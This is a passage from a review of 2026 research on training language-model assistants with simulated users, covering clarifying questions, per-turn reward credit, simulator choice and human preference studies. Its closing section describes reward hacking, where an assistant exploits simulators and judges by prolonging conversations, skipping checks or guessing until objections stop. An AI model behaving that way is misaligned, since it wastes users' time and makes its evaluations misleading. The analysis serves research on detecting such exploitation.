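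The interactivity gain is also less impressive than it looks, because the training rewarded interactivity directly. Under the judge's instructions for the final test, only an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" could get the top score, so a model could score well by asking more questions.

In the more informative test, 201 paid online workers each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Workers who used CollabLLM spent 10.4% less time than those who used the plain model, and 15.6% less than those who used the model told to ask questions. One person complained that this last assistant "asked me the same questions over and over", which suggests that telling a model to ask questions isn't enough to teach it when to stop.

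The paper also reports 17.6% higher satisfaction, which matches the percentage-point difference in how many people rated their document at least 9 out of 10 (56.9% with CollabLLM and 39.3% with the plain model). The percentages imply groups of about 60 people, so the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 35 points. Only the people who wrote the documents rated them, so the study doesn't show whether the documents were better or only felt better to write.

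CollabLLM also asked some unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the plain model. But it also didn't directly answer 28% of the clear questions, compared with 10% for the plain model. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. The illustrator might happily answer three needless questions to avoid sending one threat to a client, but wouldn't want them before every spelling check.

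### Finding the reply that made the difference

CollabLLM has to simulate several possible continuations of the conversation for every reply, which takes a lot of compute. Simulating each conversation once and scoring the result takes less, but then every reply gets the same reward, regardless of how much it helped. If the model asked a good question, wrote a poor draft and then fixed it, the poor draft would be rewarded as much as the other two replies.

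Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, divide the final reward among the replies. A second model gives every reply a score *s*, and learns to make the scores in a conversation add up to a good prediction of its result. Each reply then receives a share of the final reward:

share of reply *k* = exp(*s*ₖ / η) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ / η)

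where the sum covers all the replies, and η controls how evenly they share. Suppose η is 1, the three replies score 2, 1 and 0, and the conversation earns 0.9. The first reply gets about 0.60 of that, the second 0.22 and the third 0.08.

With one of the three training algorithms the team tried, dividing the reward raised accuracy in maths tutoring to 32.5%, from 29.1% when every reply got the same reward. It also raised document similarity from 37.4 to 44.8 and the score for medical diagnosis from 65.1 to 69.2. The paper's largest headline gain, 34.4% on maths, is for a combined score that also rewards shorter replies.

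To check whether the shares made sense, three experts picked the best and worst reply in 32 conversations. The method's picks matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with about 16 expected by chance. This suggests that the method often finds the replies that matter, though the second model only predicts results and doesn't test what would have happened with a different reply. The conversations also came from a simulated user, so a reply that works on the simulator would get credit even if it wouldn't work on a person.

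### Predicting the user's objection

A good question saves the user from correcting a bad draft. An assistant could also save that effort by anticipating the correction. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to anticipate corrections. At each turn, the model can ask a question, write a draft, or submit the last draft as final. When it writes a draft, it also predicts the user's reply. If the predicted reply is a complaint, the model revises the draft up to three times before showing it.

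During training, the simulated user also responds to the drafts that the model discarded, so the model can compare all its predictions with that user's replies. The training rewards both accurate predictions and good final results.

Accuracy on competition maths rose to 79.6%, compared with 74.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same reward. The gains over ordinary training were smaller on coding (about two points) and writing (about one point). On both those tasks, ordinary training also used a simpler prompt and stopped after its first draft. In a fairer comparison, where only the training on predictions differed, that training added 1.8 points on maths, 4.1 on coding and 1.1 on writing. It also cut the number of replies the user had to write by 8% on coding and 17% on writing. The coding scores have standard errors of about three points, so the coding gain could be luck.

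All of these users were simulated. The maths user had the reference answer, so it could object to wrong answers more reliably than a real student who doesn't know the answer. A conversation counted as a success as soon as any reply contained the reference answer. The measure of effort leaves out the hidden drafts because the user never reads them, but a real user would have to wait while the model wrote them. Zeng and colleagues call a study with people the most important next step.

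Training for the whole conversation may teach some of this anticipation by itself. Shekkizhar and colleagues applied CollabLLM's method to a two-billion-parameter model and found that it became more likely to write a plausible next message for the user, although they trained it only on the assistant's side. This doesn't show whether the model learned about people or about the simulated user it trained with.

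### Users who leave things out

Simulated users that are too helpful can be made less so by hiding part of what they say. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced random sentences in a simulated user's replies with the marker "[inaudible]". The simulated user still had its complete messages, with no sign of what had been removed. The tasks came from the shop in tau2-bench and from ToolWOZ, a benchmark about booking restaurants, hotels and trains.

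Ordinary training with these users didn't help. In the shop, a model trained with complete replies succeeded in 53.9% of tasks when replies were complete and 41.2% when 40% of the sentences were missing. A model also trained with 40% of sentences missing did no better when sentences were missing (39.2%) and worse when replies were complete (47.1%).

Asking more questions didn't help much either. On the booking tasks, telling the models that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after a missing sentence, but success changed by less than two points. The team then replayed 150 conversations from the point where a needed detail was lost. A single request to repeat that detail undid 41% of the resulting damage, though only 25% in the 105 cases that passed a later check. Asking after every missing sentence undid 12%, so the models needed to work out which missing sentence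 mattered.

The team's own training method has the model write hidden notes before each action about what the task needs, what is still missing and how it is trying to fill the gap. Training then compares actions from different conversations whose notes describe the same situation. For example, if two conversations lack a travel date, and the model asks for it in one but repeats a failed search in the other, the method can credit the question directly.

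On booking tasks with 40% of sentences missing, the smaller of two models scored 76.8% with this method and 72.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning. The larger model scored 81.5% and 74.8%, respectively. In the shop, the larger model scored 42.7% with this method, only a percentage point above the best alternative.

Most of the gain seems to come from the training method rather than from the incomplete replies. The larger model still reached 80.8% on incomplete replies when it was trained only with complete ones. Bao and colleagues point out that people don't mark what they leave out. There is no sign in the illustrator's first message that a phone call is missing, so the gap would be harder to notice than in this experiment.

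### Which simulated user trains the better assistant

All these methods depend on the simulator. Researchers usually judge a simulator by how closely its messages resemble people's. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) instead compares simulators by training an assistant with each and testing which assistant real people prefer.

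They compared four simulators, all built on the same model, Qwen2.5-14B:

- The first role-plays a user, following instructions adapted from CollabLLM's.
- The second does the same, but each conversation opens with a real person's first message.
- The third adds a randomly chosen personality, such as an impatient user who wants quick answers.
- The fourth learned to write users' messages from about 269,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models, in the same way as UserLM-8b.

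A separate copy of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, then trained with each simulator. The simulated user had a short description of its goal, which the assistant couldn't see. After each conversation of up to five exchanges, two language-model judges scored the assistant from 0 to 10. The starting assistant, judges and training method were the same each time, so any difference between the trained assistants should come from the simulators or from chance.

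The team first tested the assistants on WildBench, which has 1,024 conversations from real users. An assistant writes only the last reply in each conversation, and three other models check it against a list of about 11 requirements. The assistant whose replies meet more requirements wins. The team also had every assistant talk to every simulator, and the training judges scored the conversations out of 100.

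| Simulator used in training | Wins against the untrained assistant on WildBench | Score with the basic role-playing user | Score with the user trained on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Basic role-play | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-play with a real first message | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-play with personalities | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Trained on real messages | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

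The four trained assistants score almost the same when they talk to the basic role-playing user. When they talk to the user trained on real messages, the assistant trained with the role-playing user scores almost ten points below the best one. A developer who tested that assistant only with the simulated user it was trained with, as earlier studies did, would have missed this gap.

The team suggests that role-playing models are too predictable and cooperative, so training an assistant with them covers only a narrow range of conversations. In line with this, the gap between two of the assistants widened as conversations with the more realistic user went on. The advantage on WildBench was largest for creative writing, role-play and editing, where the result depends on what the user wants, and there was no clear difference for maths and coding.

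Using a larger model to role-play the user didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but size did matter when the simulator was trained on real messages. Assistants trained with the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter simulators won 67.9% and 68.4% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, while the one trained with the 32-billion-parameter simulator won 75.0%. A developer with money for a bigger simulator should therefore first obtain real conversations to train it on.

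### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people online to compare three of the assistants: the untrained one, one trained through basic role-play, and one trained with a simulator that had learned from real messages. Each person wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement on a topic they picked from a list. They first answered questions about their plans, such as who would read the blog post, so they had something definite in mind.

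After a practice round, each person talked to two unnamed assistants at once for at least five turns. At every turn, they saw both replies side by side, chose the better one and explained why, and the conversation continued from the reply they chose. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants, which gave at least 450 choices per pair. Ties counted towards the win rates.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
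|---|---|---|
| Trained with real messages vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with real messages vs basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |
| Basic role-play vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |

People therefore found no detectable improvement from training with the basic role-playing user, the most common kind of simulator. The assistant trained with the more realistic user was modestly better. Its win rate of 58.1% against the untrained assistant corresponds to a lead of about 57 points on Arena's scale.

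The better assistant's estimated win rate against each of the other two stayed above 50% at every turn and tended to rise as the conversation went on. The assistant trained through basic role-play stayed around 50% against the untrained one throughout.

The participants' comments help explain their choices. They often described the winning assistant's replies as personal, natural and attentive to what they had written earlier, but some found them too long or too literary. The winning assistant tended to lose when people wanted something short or in a strict format. People liked the role-play assistant's complete, tidy drafts, but often called them stiff or too full of bullet points. They valued the untrained assistant for being brief and direct, although some noticed that it lost track of earlier details.

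Some of the winning assistant's advantage may come from its simulator's first messages. The simulator trained on real messages always started from a real user's message, while the basic role-playing simulator generated its own. On WildBench, adding real first messages to the role-play closed about a third of the gap between the two assistants. The study with people didn't include the best role-playing simulator, which used real first messages and personalities. Its assistant lost to the winner on WildBench, 41.5% to 58.5%, but nobody knows whether people would notice the difference.

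The result with basic role-play seems to conflict with CollabLLM, whose simulator used much the same instructions and whose users did report better documents. But CollabLLM's assistant was larger and trained on documents with a target text, looking ahead from each reply, while Suh's trained on general conversations with one score at the end. Wu and colleagues also asked people to rate one assistant, while Suh and colleagues had them choose between two at every turn. Researchers could retrain CollabLLM's assistant with a simulator that had learned from real messages, then test both versions with people.

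The study with people measured preferences, as Arena does. It doesn't show whether the finished blog posts were better or took less time to write. It covered only English writing tasks and one assistant with three billion parameters. The other teams that trained assistants with simulated users also used models of at most eight billion parameters, so none of this work shows how much the strongest models of late 2026 would gain from such training.

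### Questions that don't lead to a right answer

Teaching a model to ask a clarifying question is easier than teaching it to use the answer. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) fine-tuned two small models on conversations about companies' financial reports. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. Afterwards, Llama 3 8B asked in 68% of ambiguous cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 71%.

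When the models asked for clarification, Llama's final answers were right only 28% of the time and Qwen's only 18%. Overall, Llama got 19% of the ambiguous cases right (0.68 × 0.28) and Qwen got 13%. A developer who measured only how often the models asked at the right moment would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

Su and Healey conclude that models mainly struggle to answer after the clarification. But when a model asked about the wrong thing, their simulated user replied "irrelevant", and the study still counted the decision to ask as correct. Some of the wrong answers therefore came from poor questions. The team could separate the two problems by giving the models the right clarification every time and counting how many answers were still wrong. This training taught the models to imitate example conversations, whereas a reward for the final answer would at least penalize both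 kinds of failure.

Models can also get better at tests of understanding people without becoming more useful to them. *Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or feels. In a typical test, the model reads a story in which someone moves an object while its owner is away, then predicts where the owner will look for it. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) used simulated conversations to evaluate four techniques that raise scores on such tests.

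None of the techniques produced a significant improvement on ChatBench's questions or on CollabLLM's writing and coding tasks. One version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.6 points lower on physics. In simulated counselling, some techniques significantly improved GPT-4o's replies, but fine-tuning made Llama's replies worse on measures of safety and ethics. The team had 100 people rank replies in conversations about problems such as a job crisis, and concluded that the gains were often too small for users to notice.

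This is less of a problem for Zeng and colleagues' method, which trains the model to predict replies within the conversation itself. But it is a reason not to assume that a better model of the user will lead to a better result for the user. Better predictions of a simulated user's objections would need the same check with people.

### How a model can exploit its simulated user

Reinforcement learning encourages any behavior that raises the reward, which can include behavior that works only on a simulated user. CollabLLM's simulated user is instructed to supply details when the assistant asks for them, so it almost always answers questions, whereas a real user may ignore them or leave. If a simulated user accepted broken work, the assistant would learn that it doesn't need to check its work. If the simulated user had the reference answer, the assistant could keep guessing until the user stopped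 objecting.

The assistant can also learn what the judges reward. In Suh and colleagues' study, training with a basic role-play simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points when it was tested with that same simulator. The score still rose by 12 points when the assistant was tested with a simulator trained on real messages, yet people preferred the assistant only 50.6% of the time. The people did only writing tasks, so the figures aren't fully comparable. But testing with the more realistic simulator would also have wrongly suggested success, perhaps because the judges were the same ones used in training.

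A simulator that learned from real people can become exploitable as training goes on. It learned from people's responses to the ChatGPT models of 2023 and 2024. As the assistant changes, its conversations may become unlike any in those records, and the simulator's replies will then be guesses. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns, or regularly collecting new conversations between people and the latest assistant. The first option is cheaper, but if the simulation stops too soon, the assistant gets no reward for asking a question whose benefit appears later.

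A model can also collect more reward by prolonging the conversation. When Zeng and colleagues removed the penalty for effort, every writing conversation ran to the limit of six turns. The assistant showed users 45% more text, but the writing score rose only from 19.1 to 19.2. Maths and coding scores rose by about three points, so a developer has to decide how much of the user's time an improvement is worth.

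CollabLLM's formula also penalises length, but higher interactivity can outweigh the penalty. With the settings used for documents, raising interactivity from 0.4 to 0.7 offsets the penalty for 3,000 extra tokens, or roughly 2,000 words. The penalty also stops growing at 10,000 tokens for documents and 2,000 for code and maths, so text beyond that adds no further penalty. CollabLLM's conversations were shorter than the plain model's, so this incentive didn't dominate, but it might have more effect with a stronger model or longer training.

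Neither study with people could have detected this problem well, because both set a minimum length. CollabLLM's participants had to continue for at least eight turns and Suh's for at least five, even if they had what they wanted after two. In a better test, researchers would pay participants a fixed amount, assign each one an assistant at random, and let them stop whenever they liked. The researchers would record how long participants took and how many gave up, and have outsiders judge the finished work without seeing the conversation. If the trained assistant kept people longer and their work was no better, it would have learned to prolong conversations.

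Researchers could directly test whether the assistant's questions help. Each time the assistant was about to ask one, a coin flip would decide whether it asked or gave its best answer immediately. If people who got the immediate answer finished sooner with work that was just as good, the questions had wasted time. The same data would show which questions were worth asking, such as those about facts only the user knows.

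A developer could catch an assistant exploiting the simulator by running a small test with people at several points during training. If the simulated score kept rising while people's results stayed flat, further training would be improving the assistant only for the simulator. Such tests can't detect very small changes; with at least 90 people per comparison, Suh and colleagues' intervals extended about four points either way. But a test of that size was enough to show that a 20-point gain with a simulated user made no detectable difference to real users.
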